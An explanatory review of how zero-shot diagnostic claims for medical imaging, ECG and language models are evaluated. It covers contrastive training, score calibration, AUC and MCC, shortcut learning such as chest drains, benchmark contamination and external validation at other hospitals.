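# Evaluating Zero-Shot Clinical Claims of Machine-Learning Models: Evidence of Clinical Reasoning versus Pattern Matching

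## What a zero-shot clinical claim is

A zero-shot clinical claim is a claim that a machine-learning model can assign diagnoses to patients without having been trained on labelled examples of that diagnostic task. The model takes a chest X-ray, a CT scan, an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) or a written account of the case, and outputs a diagnostic label such as "pneumonia" or "atrial fibrillation".

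Most diagnostic software is instead built by supervised training. Experts mark thousands of X-rays as showing or not showing a given disease, and developers adjust the model until its outputs agree with the marks. Expert time is costly, and the finished model can output only the labels on its list. *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images…* (Tiu, Talius and colleagues, 2022) introduced the chest X-ray model CheXzero. It reports that using even 1% of the labels in three standard X-ray collections takes 1,000, 1,609 or 2,243 labels, depending on the collection. A zero-shot model skips the supervised stage, and in principle a user can ask it about a new disease by typing the disease's name.

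Strictly, "zero-shot" also rules out worked examples in the prompt, the text a user gives the model. A March 2025 test ran eight language models both without and with such examples. In the first mode, according to the trade-press report *LLMs near physician diagnosis but lag in triage*, the investigators told each model only to act as a senior doctor and name the most likely diagnosis. In the second, they gave the model 47 solved cases before the case it had to diagnose. The second mode required no retraining, but it was not zero-shot. Both modes used vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a patient with an answer that the test's makers fixed in advance.

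### Prompt-matching models and language models

In medicine, "zero-shot" describes two quite different kinds of system. One kind, the prompt-matching model, compares an image or a signal with phrases a user supplies and scores how well each phrase fits. CheXzero does this for chest X-rays, CT-CLIP for chest CT (Hamamci, Er and colleagues, 2026, *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*), and ZETA for ECGs (Tang, Pham and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Multimodal Zero-Shot ECG Diagnosis via Structured Clinical Knowledge Alignment*). There are enough studies on X-rays alone for a systematic review (Guerrero-Tamayo, Oleagordia-Ruiz and Garcia-Zapirain, 2026, *Vision-language zero-shot models for radiographic image classification*).

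General language models, and multimodal models that also accept images, take in a written case and produce text. A typical study of them appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026. According to the trade-press report *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*, the investigators gave 21 off-the-shelf models 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and asked them questions at successive stages of each case. The models included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, both since superseded.

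Developers call both kinds foundation models, meaning models trained once on large, broad data and then applied to many tasks. A prompt-matching model scores only the phrases on the user's list, so it can't identify a disease the user left off. A language model's answers aren't limited to a list, so someone has to judge whether its text is correct. Medical students did this in the *JAMA Network Open* study.

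### How CheXzero gets from reports to a diagnosis

CheXzero adapts the method behind CLIP, a general computer vision model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained CLIP on 400 million images and their captions from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors, or long lists of numbers, in the same space. A program can therefore measure how closely an image and a sentence match by computing the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

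The training is contrastive, meaning it pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Tiu and colleagues started from CLIP's pretrained weights, so their model had already learned from internet photographs, and trained it on MIMIC-CXR, a public archive of chest X-rays with the radiologists' reports. They report training on 377,110 image-report pairs, which is every image from the archive's 227,835 examinations. They also write that they kept only the frontal view where an examination had several images, which does not quite fit that total. From each report they used the "impression", the radiologist's short summary of their conclusions.

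One step of training goes like this. The program draws a batch of 64 X-rays with their 64 reports and computes the similarity of every X-ray to every report, 4,096 numbers in all. Of these, 64 belong to true pairs and 4,032 to false ones. In CLIP's version of the method, which Tiu and colleagues followed closely, each image i then contributes a penalty:

penalty for image i = −log [ e^(k·s_ii) / (e^(k·s_i1) + e^(k·s_i2) + … + e^(k·s_iN)) ]

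Here s_ij is the similarity of image i to report j, N is the batch size, and k is a multiplier learned during training. The penalty is close to zero when the image resembles its own report far more than the others. A second penalty does the same for each report, comparing it with the X-rays in the batch, and the program adjusts both encoders to lower the average of the two. After four passes through the archive, the encoders place an X-ray with fluid around the lungs near sentences about fluid around the lungs, although the program never receives a list of diseases.

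Diagnosis uses the same method. To look for consolidation, the filling of the lung's air spaces with fluid or other material, the program encodes the X-ray and two short texts, "consolidation" and "no consolidation". It computes the similarity between the X-ray and each text, then applies a softmax, which converts the two similarities into positive numbers that add up to 1. The number for "consolidation" is the score.

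Each finding is paired with its own negation because one chest can show several abnormalities at once. CLIP spreads its shares over all the candidate labels, which suits photographs of a single object. Yang, in *whyxrayclip / test.py*, a sample script for another chest X-ray model, applies the softmax to "enlarged heart" and "pleural effusion" together, so the two numbers must add up to 1 even though a patient may well have both.

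### Why the score is not a probability of disease

Suppose that an X-ray has a similarity of 0.30 to "consolidation" and 0.28 to "no consolidation". With two prompts the softmax reduces to

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (0.30 − 0.28)))

With no multiplier (k = 1), the score is 0.505, which looks like a coin toss. Multiplying the difference by 100 raises the score to 0.88, which looks like a fairly confident diagnosis, even though the X-ray and the encoders are the same. Developers use different values of k. Yang's script uses 100. Radford and colleagues learned k during training and capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable. Tang and colleagues use a setting for ZETA that amounts to multiplying by 2, which would give 0.51 here.

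Tiu and colleagues describe CheXzero as taking a softmax between the positive and negative "logits" and state no multiplier. But they write that their training procedure closely follows CLIP's, and in CLIP "logits" are similarities already scaled by the multiplier. A reader therefore cannot tell from the paper whether the example would come out at 0.505 or much nearer to 0.88.

The size of the multiplier hardly affects how patients are ranked. A larger multiplier stretches a single model's scores without changing their order, but CheXzero averages the scores of ten saved versions of the model, so its order can shift a little. The multiplier matters a great deal if a doctor sees "0.88" on a screen. The formula compares two phrases and doesn't account for how common consolidation is among the patients at hand. Only a count of real patients can show whether 88 of every 100 with that score have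 consolidation. This is a question of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For yes-or-no answers, Tiu and colleagues picked the cut-off for each condition that worked best on a set of labelled X-rays, rather than reading the scores as probabilities.

### Measuring accuracy

Once there is a cut-off, the model flags some patients and clears the rest. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. If 50 of 1,000 X-rays show consolidation, and a model flags 40 of those 50 along with 95 of the other 950, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Yet only 40 of the 135 X-rays it flags, fewer than one in three, show consolidation. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that plain accuracy is a poor guide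 when disease is rare, because a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate where 5% of cases are positive, even though it detects none of them.

Moving the cut-off trades sensitivity against specificity. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all possible cut-offs as the probability that the model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. CheXzero's headline result is a mean AUC of 0.889 over five findings, which does not by itself determine how many patients the model would miss at the cut-off a hospital chose.

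An AUC of 0.5 is also not always the right baseline. *MS-ECG-FM* (Lewis, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a study of ECG models from Apple and MIT, included an encoder with random weights for comparison. With a simple classifier on top, fitted to labelled tracings, this encoder reached a mean AUC of 0.836 across the study's diagnostic tasks, while the best trained model reached 0.936. Neither figure is a zero-shot score, because the classifier used labels, but the comparison gives an idea of how high an AUC can be without training the encoder.

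Each of these measures needs a reference standard, the diagnosis that the test treats as correct. Tiu and colleagues compared CheXzero with radiologists on X-rays for which the standard was the agreement of five board-certified radiologists looking at images. A high score on these X-rays means agreement with expert readers, who can miss what a CT scan or biopsy would find. Hamamci and colleagues used a weaker standard for most of their scans. They labeled 1,000 written reports by hand for 18 abnormalities, counting any that a report did not mention as absent, then trained a text classifier on these labels and used it to label the other 24,692 reports. Since CT-CLIP also learned from such reports, its score on these labels partly measures how well it predicts what radiologists at that hospital tend to write. In a vignette, the correct diagnosis is certain only because the case writer chose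 it.

### How much supervision "zero-shot" leaves in

In computer vision, as Radford and colleagues note, zero-shot learning usually meant recognising categories of object that were absent from training. They deliberately widened the term to cover datasets on which the model had not trained. The medical papers use it more loosely still, and the disease in a zero-shot test may not be new to the model. CheXzero, for example, trained on radiologists' reports, which often mention consolidation, but it had no labels stating whether each image showed consolidation.

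Clinicians did supervise the model, through the reports that radiologists wrote in the course of their work. Radford and colleagues note that researchers have called methods of this type unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. They prefer "natural language supervision", which is the most accurate of these names. Tiu and colleagues acknowledge that learning from reports limits the model. It cannot be expected to find a condition that the reports never mention, and if they describe atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung) without using the word, a prompt containing the word may fail.

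Lewis and colleagues point out that earlier ECG–text models, including D-BETA, on which ZETA is built, relied for supervision on machine-generated interpretation reports, which rule-based software has historically produced. A model trained on such reports may have learned much of its skill from the software's rules, in which case high agreement with conventional ECG labels would be less surprising.

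Developers of zero-shot models also use labels during development. Tiu and colleagues report that they repeatedly queried a labelled validation set to choose training settings and cut-offs, and they also used it to pick the ten saved versions. Hamamci and colleagues tried seven wordings for CT-CLIP's prompts, from "There is no {abnormality}" to "{Abnormality} is not present", and kept the one with the best classification scores, which require labels to compute. Prompt wording can affect performance. Radford and colleagues gained almost 5 percentage points on a standard photograph benchmark by rephrasing their prompts and averaging over 80 variants.

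Prompts that make sense to a doctor are not always the best prompts for the model. For ZETA, Tang and colleagues had language models draft observations for and against each heart condition, such as "PR interval > 200 ms" and "PR interval < 200 ms", and a doctor specialising in cardiology then corrected them. The corrected list raised the AUC on three of six test sets, left one unchanged, and lowered it on two. The larger drop was from 0.792 to 0.724. Tang and colleagues suspect that the smaller drop occurred because the doctor had removed repetitive phrases that were useless to clinicians but may have helped the prediction.

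Zero-shot performance also depends partly on how often a concept appeared in training. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared the frequency of concepts in the training data of CLIP-type models with how well the models later handled them. The relation was log-linear, so each equal step up in accuracy required multiplying the number of examples. It held across model types, training sets and prompting strategies, and in an experiment on wholly synthetic data. The study used everyday images, so its slope should not be applied to medicine. But the direction of the relation is a problem for the most attractive promise of zero-shot diagnosis, the recognition of rare diseases for which no one has labelled data, because rare diseases are also rare in the reports used for training.

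General language models raise a harder problem because outsiders cannot inspect their training data. McKinney and colleagues note that developers often train them on large, undisclosed collections of text, which may include published case reports, and that a public benchmark can end up in the training data after its release. The 29 vignettes in the *JAMA Network Open* study came from the MSD Manual's web modules, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*, so a model's training data could have included them or discussions of them. Medical exam questions circulate online with their answers, and a solved question in the training text is effectively a labelled example. For a closed model, "zero-shot" therefore describes the prompt, and readers usually have to trust that it also describes the training.

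### From a high score to safe use

A zero-shot result is a score on a test set, but people rarely treat it as only that. They usually move from "the model scores highly" to "the model detects the disease", then to "the model reasons clinically", and finally to "the model is safe to use". Each claim needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it.

A high score is evidence of detection only if it depends on signs of the disease. It may instead depend on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data without being a sign of the disease, or on a confounder such as age or hospital, which is linked to both the input and the label. Matching inputs to text may encourage reliance on shortcuts. *NESA* (2026), a study of ECG–text training, describes how a model can come to match a diagnostic phrase to a few dominant segments of the tracing and ignore the rest of the evidence. The study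 used a different training method to address this, then deleted those segments to check whether the tracing and text still agreed. Tests on patients from other hospitals, tests that withhold the image, and audits by age, sex and race help check what the score depends on. A language model may also score well because it remembers the case.

Even when a model truly detects a condition, the result doesn't show how it reached the answer. A clinician draws up a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings, and orders tests to narrow it down. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that all 21 models in the *JAMA Network Open* study reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly on the differential. Naming the right disease once all the findings are available is evidently a different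 skill from identifying the plausible conditions early on, and a test that scores only the final answer cannot separate the two. Rewriting the cases and having experts review the model's explanations are ways to test for that difference.

Safety depends on factors outside the model, including which patients it sees, where the hospital sets the cut-off and what the doctor does with the output. Hamamci and colleagues report that experts rated their chat model for CT scans above its rivals, but in the same paper they call it far from ready for clinical deployment. McKinney and colleagues describe testing a model first on past records, then in a live clinic without letting its output affect care, and finally in a randomised comparison with routine care. A good trial could show that a model helps patients in a given clinic even if it does not reason like a doctor. Clinical reasoning still matters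 for judging whether the benefit would hold for a new scanner, an unusual patient or a disease that the trial did not include.

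## How clinical reasoning could be told apart from pattern matching

Researchers in medical education have studied clinical reasoning for decades without agreeing on a definition. Gruppen (2016), in *Clinical Reasoning*, notes that many articles on the subject never define it, and that a term covering any thought a physician has about a patient is too broad to guide teaching or testing. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of scoring schemes, treats this lack of agreement as established. People who agree on everything a model does can therefore still disagree about whether it reasons clinically.

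Gruppen describes clinical reasoning as a cycle. A physician combines her medical knowledge with the first facts about a patient to form a picture of the problem. That picture guides what she asks, examines and orders next, and she revises it as she learns more, until she is confident enough to settle on a diagnosis or a treatment. Researchers can test four parts of this separately: generating hypotheses, choosing tests, updating probabilities and choosing treatment. Most have concentrated on diagnosis. In Gruppen's view, this is because a diagnosis is simply right or wrong, whereas physicians can make plausible arguments for quite different treatments.

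Updating probabilities is the one part of clinical reasoning with an exact rule, Bayes' theorem. The odds of disease after a test result equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which for a positive result is the sensitivity divided by the share of healthy patients the test wrongly flags. For the invented consolidation model in the previous section, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. One patient in 20 was ill, so a positive result raises the odds from 1:19 to 8:19, a probability of about 30%. If a patient has a fever and a cough and the doctor already thought consolidation as likely as not, the same result raises the odds from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of about 89%. A prompt-matching model that receives only the X-ray gives the same score in both situations.

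### Experienced physicians also match patterns

Early studies recorded physicians and students as they interviewed actors playing patients. People at every level of training formed a few hypotheses within minutes and then gathered information to test them, so this method could not explain why experts did better. Later work attributed the difference to what experts know. According to Gruppen, the most reproducible result in the field is that performance depends on content. A physician's success with a problem in one discipline predicts little about her success in another, and performance is inconsistent even across cases with the same diagnosis.

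One account of how physicians store this knowledge is the illness script, which Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2015) describe in *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*. A script is a network of facts about a disease, including what has gone wrong in the body, the circumstances that make the disease likely, and the resulting symptoms and signs. In their example, a young woman comes in clutching the left side of her head and says her headache started slowly. The physician's migraine script comes to mind without effort, and he expects severe, throbbing pain and sensitivity to light. If she also has a fever, the migraine script no longer fits. A script for brain abscess comes to mind, and he looks for evidence that would distinguish the two conditions.

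Psychologists describe this switch with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, largely unconscious recognition (Type 1) from slow, deliberate, rule-based analysis (Type 2). Recognition can work well. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* cites experiments in which radiologists detected abnormalities with around 70% accuracy after seeing an image for 200 milliseconds, and work in which people diagnosed a skin condition more accurately if they had just seen a similar case. Coderre and colleagues (2003) compared the strategies experts and novices used on clinical cases and found significantly higher odds of success with pattern recognition than with testing hypotheses one by one. People may fall back on testing hypotheses when they fail to recognise a case, so the comparison doesn't prove that recognition caused the success. It is still evidence against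 the idea that pattern recognition is a poor substitute for proper diagnosis.

Fast thinking does not account for most mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds that knowledge gaps contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at removing biases has had inconsistent benefits. *Cardiac examination and the effect of dual-processing instruction in a cardiopulmonary simulator* cites a study of written cases in which experienced physicians erred mostly by misidentifying the critical features, so that they matched a pattern based on the wrong details.

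A good deal of expert diagnosis is pattern recognition, although Gruppen notes that some writers refuse to call "mere" pattern recognition clinical reasoning. Pattern matching is therefore not in itself a fault in a model. Evaluators need to determine whether the patterns a model uses are signs of the disease or shortcuts.

### The chest drain

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. In script terms, the visible edge of the collapsed lung is a consequence of the disease, while the drain is there because a doctor has already found it. A radiologist who sees a drain will also reasonably suspect a collapsed lung, but the drain does not help find untreated patients.

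Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a collapsed lung. Of those 100, 80 already have a drain. Among the other 900, nine have a drain for some other reason, such as fluid around the lung. The model recognises only drains, so it flags 89 patients and is right about 80 of them. Its sensitivity is 80%, its specificity is 99%, and about 90% of its alarms are correct, but it misses all 20 patients whose collapsed lung has not yet been treated.

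The AUC does not show this either. If we draw a random ill patient and a random healthy one, the chance that only the ill one has a drain is 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.792. In another 20.6% of draws, both have a drain or neither does, and these ties count half, which brings the total to 0.895. CheXzero averaged about the same, 0.889, over its five findings, so an AUC this high cannot by itself rule out a shortcut. If the hospital removed the 80 treated patients, the AUC would fall to 0.495, which is about chance.

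Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found a milder version of this pattern in real data. They examined a network trained by supervision on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist looked through the network's errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. He then marked every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not, and 80% had one. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without, against 0.87 overall. When the network flagged a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. (If all three AUCs used the same healthy X-rays, the overall figure should be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91, so they probably rest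 on slightly different sets.)

An AUC of 0.77 is well above chance, so this network had learned something besides drains. Still, it did worst on untreated patients, who most needed it because an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually benign. The network was not a zero-shot model, but zero-shot models are exposed to the same problem. Radiologists may well mention the drain and the pneumothorax in the same report, so a model trained on reports could learn to match the word "pneumothorax" to the drain.

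Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for cases where a single label covers subgroups on which a model performs very differently. This can happen without a shortcut. Their hip-fracture model had an AUC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 98.1%, but its sensitivity was only 90.0% on subtle fractures and 91.1% on fractures of the femoral neck, one of the less common types. They also tried to find subgroups automatically by clustering X-rays according to the network's internal features. In the pneumothorax data, 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. This method did not usefully separate subgroups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

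Others have since traced further effects to the drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that the gap in pneumothorax classifiers' performance between men and women was significant on the natural mix of patients, but not after the researchers balanced the sexes by the presence of drains. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models that accept both images and text failed on an entire finding despite good average accuracy. It also gives a reason to treat exact figures with caution. Some X-rays in ChestX-ray14 are labelled positive although the patient had already been treated, so a model that "misses" one may be reading the image correctly. The researchers therefore repeated their main test on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

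### Why the model's own explanation does not settle it

A language model, unlike a prompt-matching model, will explain its diagnosis if asked. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models on both their diagnoses and their reasoning, which had to cite the patient's data and closely match an expert panel's reasoning. Across 3,033 case-model pairs, the two scores never differed by three points or more. The paper concludes that this agreement rules out superficial pattern matching, but it adds that a full answer is beyond its scope.

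High scores for both diagnosis and explanation don't show that a model reasoned clinically, because it could recognise the disease from a shortcut and then write the textbook explanation for that disease. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) distinguish expressed reasoning, which is what a response shows about the use of evidence and the grounds for a decision, from the computation that produced the answer. The two may differ, and an explanation is faithful only to the degree that it reflects what determined the answer. They cite research by Zeng and colleagues in which models often mispredicted how a change to the prompt would alter their own output. A rubric can grade expressed reasoning, but Jiang and colleagues write that testing faithfulness requires an experiment in which researchers change the evidence and see whether the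 answer changes.

### Predictions that can fail

The five predictions below describe how a model that relies on signs of disease should behave when researchers alter its input. The drain-only model is a useful check on these predictions because it would pass some of the tests.

**Accuracy should fall when the evidence is withheld.** Researchers test this by removing the image, or replacing it with another patient's, and measuring the model's remaining accuracy, called the blind baseline. A model that does nearly as well without the X-ray was not relying on it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, found that a medical model given only the text of the questions outscored two systems that were also given the X-ray. The drain-only model would pass this test, since a blank image contains no drain. A drop in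 accuracy therefore shows that the model uses something in the image, but not what it uses.

A model that reasons clinically should give the same answer when an irrelevant detail changes. In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models* (2025), Cai, Wang and colleagues inserted medically irrelevant information into exam questions, and clinicians checked the edits. The neurology resident Liam McCoy found that leading models overrated trivial details, according to ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* (2025). But a model can also pass this test by ignoring its input. One system that Lotfinia and colleagues tested answered "Yes" whatever the image, so an irrelevant change would not have altered its answer.

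**The answer should change when a decisive finding changes.** Combined with the previous test, this is much harder to pass by accident. Researchers can add a fever to the migraine case, or compare X-rays of a collapsed lung without a drain to X-rays of a re-expanded lung with one. The drain-only model gets both kinds of X-ray wrong. However, the test covers only the findings that researchers chose to vary, and a model may pass because it has learned that the word "fever" goes with infection, without being able to weigh a fever against the rest of the case. If the images were edited, the model may also be responding to traces of the editing.

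**Performance should carry over to new hospitals and rare presentations.** External validation tests performance at new hospitals, and separate subgroup scores test it on rare presentations. A model that has learned the markings of one hospital's scanner will do worse elsewhere, but one that has learned to spot chest drains may not, because hospitals everywhere put drains into patients with collapsed lungs. Good results at a second hospital therefore rule out local shortcuts but not shared ones. Poor results are ambiguous too. The hip-fracture model did worse on subtle fractures, but so might a physician with little experience of them.

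A model's stated probabilities should change as new findings require. Medical schools test this skill with the script concordance test, in which the test-taker reads a short case and a hypothesis, then a new piece of information, and judges how much more or less likely the hypothesis has become. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that language models often scored below senior residents because of overconfidence. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested numerical estimates instead. OpenAI's o1-preview, since superseded, estimated the probability of disease before and after a test in five primary-care cases that 553 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had already answered. The model did about as well as the older GPT-4, and the clinicians' estimates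 varied far more widely than either model's.

Five cases is a small sample, and the reference probabilities came from an expert panel that drew on published estimates. A model trained on the same literature could recall the right number without updating a probability. A case with an invented disease frequency and an invented test would distinguish recall from calculation, because the model could reach the correct answer only by calculating it.

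### Brittleness and behaviour

Researchers disagree about what failures on such tests mean. Merenda, Gomez-Perez and Rigau (2026) evaluated 77 language models in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* and frame the open question as whether the models genuinely reason or do sophisticated pattern matching. *Critique of impure reason* (2025), a review of medical language models, urges researchers to study how models behave when they reason, not only how accurate they are. The trade press has been quicker to draw conclusions. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* covers an experiment that replaced the right answers to exam questions with "None of the other answers". The argument behind such a headline is that a physician who knows why an answer is right will notice when it is missing, so a model that does worse on the altered questions must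 have reached its earlier answers some other way.

Unless researchers test physicians on the same altered cases, that argument would also imply that physicians don't reason, because their performance is inconsistent too. Gruppen lists fatigue, stress and the patient they have just seen among the things that change it, and a recent similar case can sway the diagnosis of a skin condition. Brittle performance is good evidence that a model's score will not hold up in practice. It becomes evidence about the model's reasoning when physicians handle the same changes without trouble, or when researchers can identify the shortcut that the change removed.

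Others hold that behaviour on well-chosen cases is the only usable standard. Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed in *Science* in 1959 that researchers judge diagnostic systems on complex clinical cases, and Brodeur and colleagues write that the standard has held ever since. Developers of diagnostic software have long used the case conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which a physician works through a difficult case whose answer is known. Nobody can inspect the computation behind a physician's diagnosis either. Medical schools assess students on their behaviour, through oral examinations, simulated patients and written notes, so on this view it would be odd to require proof of inner reasoning from a model.

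This seems right, but the result depends on the cases and the scoring. Brodeur and colleagues checked whether o1-preview had memorised the published conference cases. It listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of those published before its training data ended and in 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 34 of the 143 cases were later, too few to rule out a moderate effect of memory. The scoring can also mislead. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the newsletter writer allenlimd objects that the study's rubric for treatment decisions adds up points with no penalty for unnecessary or wrong tests, so a model that lists everything earns most of the points.

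Choosing the cases is also difficult because editors select case conferences that puzzle physicians, and the cases that are hard for physicians may not be the ones that are hard for a model that uses a shortcut. Many collapsed lungs without a drain are routine for a radiologist, so an examiner looking for hard cases would have had no reason to include them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues only learned that these cases mattered by going through the network's mistakes.

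## Accuracy on patients from other hospitals

Developers usually test a model first on patients set aside at random from the hospital that supplied the training data. These patients are new to the model, but their scans come from the same machines and the same radiologists wrote their reports, so any quirk of the hospital that helped the model in training will help it again in the test. In *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*, Durugöl, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the two groups' reports are in CT-RATE, the Istanbul collection of chest CT scans used to train CT-CLIP. They found that 59% of the sentences in the held-back reports appear word for word in at least 50 training reports.

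External validation tests a model on a held-out cohort from a different hospital, region or period. This is a harder test because local quirks disappear there or lose their link to the disease. The result is also harder to interpret, because the new hospital may have sicker patients, other scanners and a different way of labelling disease, and any of these can change the score.

### CheXzero in California and Spain

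CheXzero was trained on X-rays taken in Boston. Tiu and colleagues tested it on 500 X-rays from Stanford Hospital in California, the test set of the CheXpert collection, and on 39,053 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. At Stanford its mean AUC over five findings was 0.889, ranging from 0.816 for atelectasis to 0.932 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The best supervised model reached 0.931, and a more ordinary supervised network, DenseNet-121, reached 0.902. CheXzero scored 0.013 below DenseNet-121, even though DenseNet-121 had trained on other Stanford X-rays and CheXzero had not.

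To compare CheXzero with three radiologists, who give yes-or-no answers and not scores, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN count the ill and healthy patients the reader classified correctly, FP counts the healthy patients flagged as ill, and FN counts the ill patients missed. A perfect reader scores 1 and a guesser scores about 0. The invented consolidation model from the first section, with TP = 40, FP = 95, FN = 10 and TN = 855, would score 0.45.

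CheXzero averaged 0.523 and the radiologists 0.530. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is fairly narrow, from −0.043 to 0.034. The 500 X-rays are too few for a precise comparison on single findings. For consolidation, for example, the interval runs from −0.090 to 0.123. On the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, CheXzero was significantly better than the radiologists at detecting an enlarged heart (0.743 against 0.678) and significantly worse at detecting atelectasis (0.646 against 0.692).

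These F1 figures come from the paper's table, which agrees with its text. CheXzero is ahead on pleural effusion in a figure caption but behind in the table, at 0.704 against 0.737. The table also wrongly gives the radiologists' MCC for pleural effusion as 0.548, the same as for atelectasis. Their average of 0.530 is correct only if the pleural effusion figure is about 0.67.

CheXzero matched radiologists on a task where they often disagree with one another. The radiologists' mean MCC for consolidation was only 0.359 when measured against the consensus reading of five colleagues.

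The paper's tables list CheXzero as using 0% of the labels, which is true only of training. Its developers used labelled X-rays from Stanford to choose which ten saved versions to average and where to set the cut-offs. The best single version had an MCC of 0.473, well short of the radiologists' 0.530, and averaging the ten raised it to 0.523. The headline result, parity with radiologists, therefore depends on choices made using Stanford labels, and the test X-rays also came from Stanford. A hospital with no labels of its own could not have repeated the procedure.

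PadChest is a cleaner test because nobody used its labels for tuning and AUC requires no cut-off. Among the 57 findings with more than 50 cases, CheXzero reached an AUC of at least 0.70 on 38, including 6 with at least 0.90, and fell below 0.70 on the other 19, a third of the list. For eight labels, Tiu and colleagues compared it with CheXNet, a supervised model that they describe as trained on PadChest.

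| Label (PadChest) | CheXzero AUC | CheXNet AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Oedema | 0.961 | 0.939 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.898 | 0.908 |
| Consolidation | 0.871 | 0.840 |
| Atelectasis | 0.798 | 0.794 |
| Pneumonia | 0.789 | 0.806 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.766 | 0.873 |
| No finding | 0.755 | 0.871 |
| Lesion | 0.651 | 0.707 |

CheXzero did slightly better on three labels, but it did worse on others, including lesions, by larger margins. The weaker result on lesions may be partly due to image size, since the developers shrank every X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels and suggest that larger images would help with small abnormalities.

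The poor "no finding" result matters to any hospital that wants software to clear normal X-rays, but the prompts may have caused it. If the researchers used their usual pair of a label and its negation, the model had to choose between "no finding" and "no no finding".

Other groups' results with CheXzero can be much lower. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) lists a mean AUC of 0.56 for it on five CheXpert labels, after preparing images and mapping labels the same way for every model. The paper includes this number only as context, and the drop from 0.889 looks more like a mismatch in the set-up than a weakness in the model. A hospital that downloads a model could have the same problem, because it also has to build its own set-up. *RadPRISM* (2026) reports a zero-shot AUC of 0.861 for a newer chest X-ray model on X-rays from Stanford, outside the institution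 where the model was trained. That average covers a different list of findings, from 0.973 for pneumothorax down to 0.767 for fractures, so it can't be compared directly with CheXzero's.

### Chest CT, and what "zero-shot" allows

Hamamci and colleagues trained CT-CLIP on 20,000 patients from a single hospital in Istanbul. They tested it on 1,304 other patients from that hospital and on two American cohorts, RAD-ChestCT (3,630 scans) and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (1,024 scans). As a supervised baseline, they trained CT-Net, an existing network, on labels for the same Istanbul scans. CT-CLIP's mean AUC exceeded CT-Net's by 0.102 in Istanbul, 0.085 on RAD-ChestCT and 0.087 in Pittsburgh.

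The scores behind those margins are less impressive. Durugöl and colleagues report that CT-CLIP scored 0.731 in Istanbul and 0.629 on RAD-ChestCT. *EXACT* (2026), a paper about a rival CT model, gives almost the same scores, 0.731 and 0.625. If CT-CLIP led CT-Net by 0.085 on RAD-ChestCT, CT-Net must have scored about 0.54 there, barely above chance, so CT-CLIP's lead over it is little evidence about supervised models in general. Durugöl and colleagues also fitted a simple classifier to the Istanbul labels, using a stronger image encoder, and it scored 0.817 on RAD-ChestCT.

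The fall from 0.731 to 0.629 also combines a change in patients with a change in the findings averaged. The Istanbul average covers 18 findings. RAD-ChestCT has no label for one of them and merges two kinds of calcification into one label, so its average covers 16.

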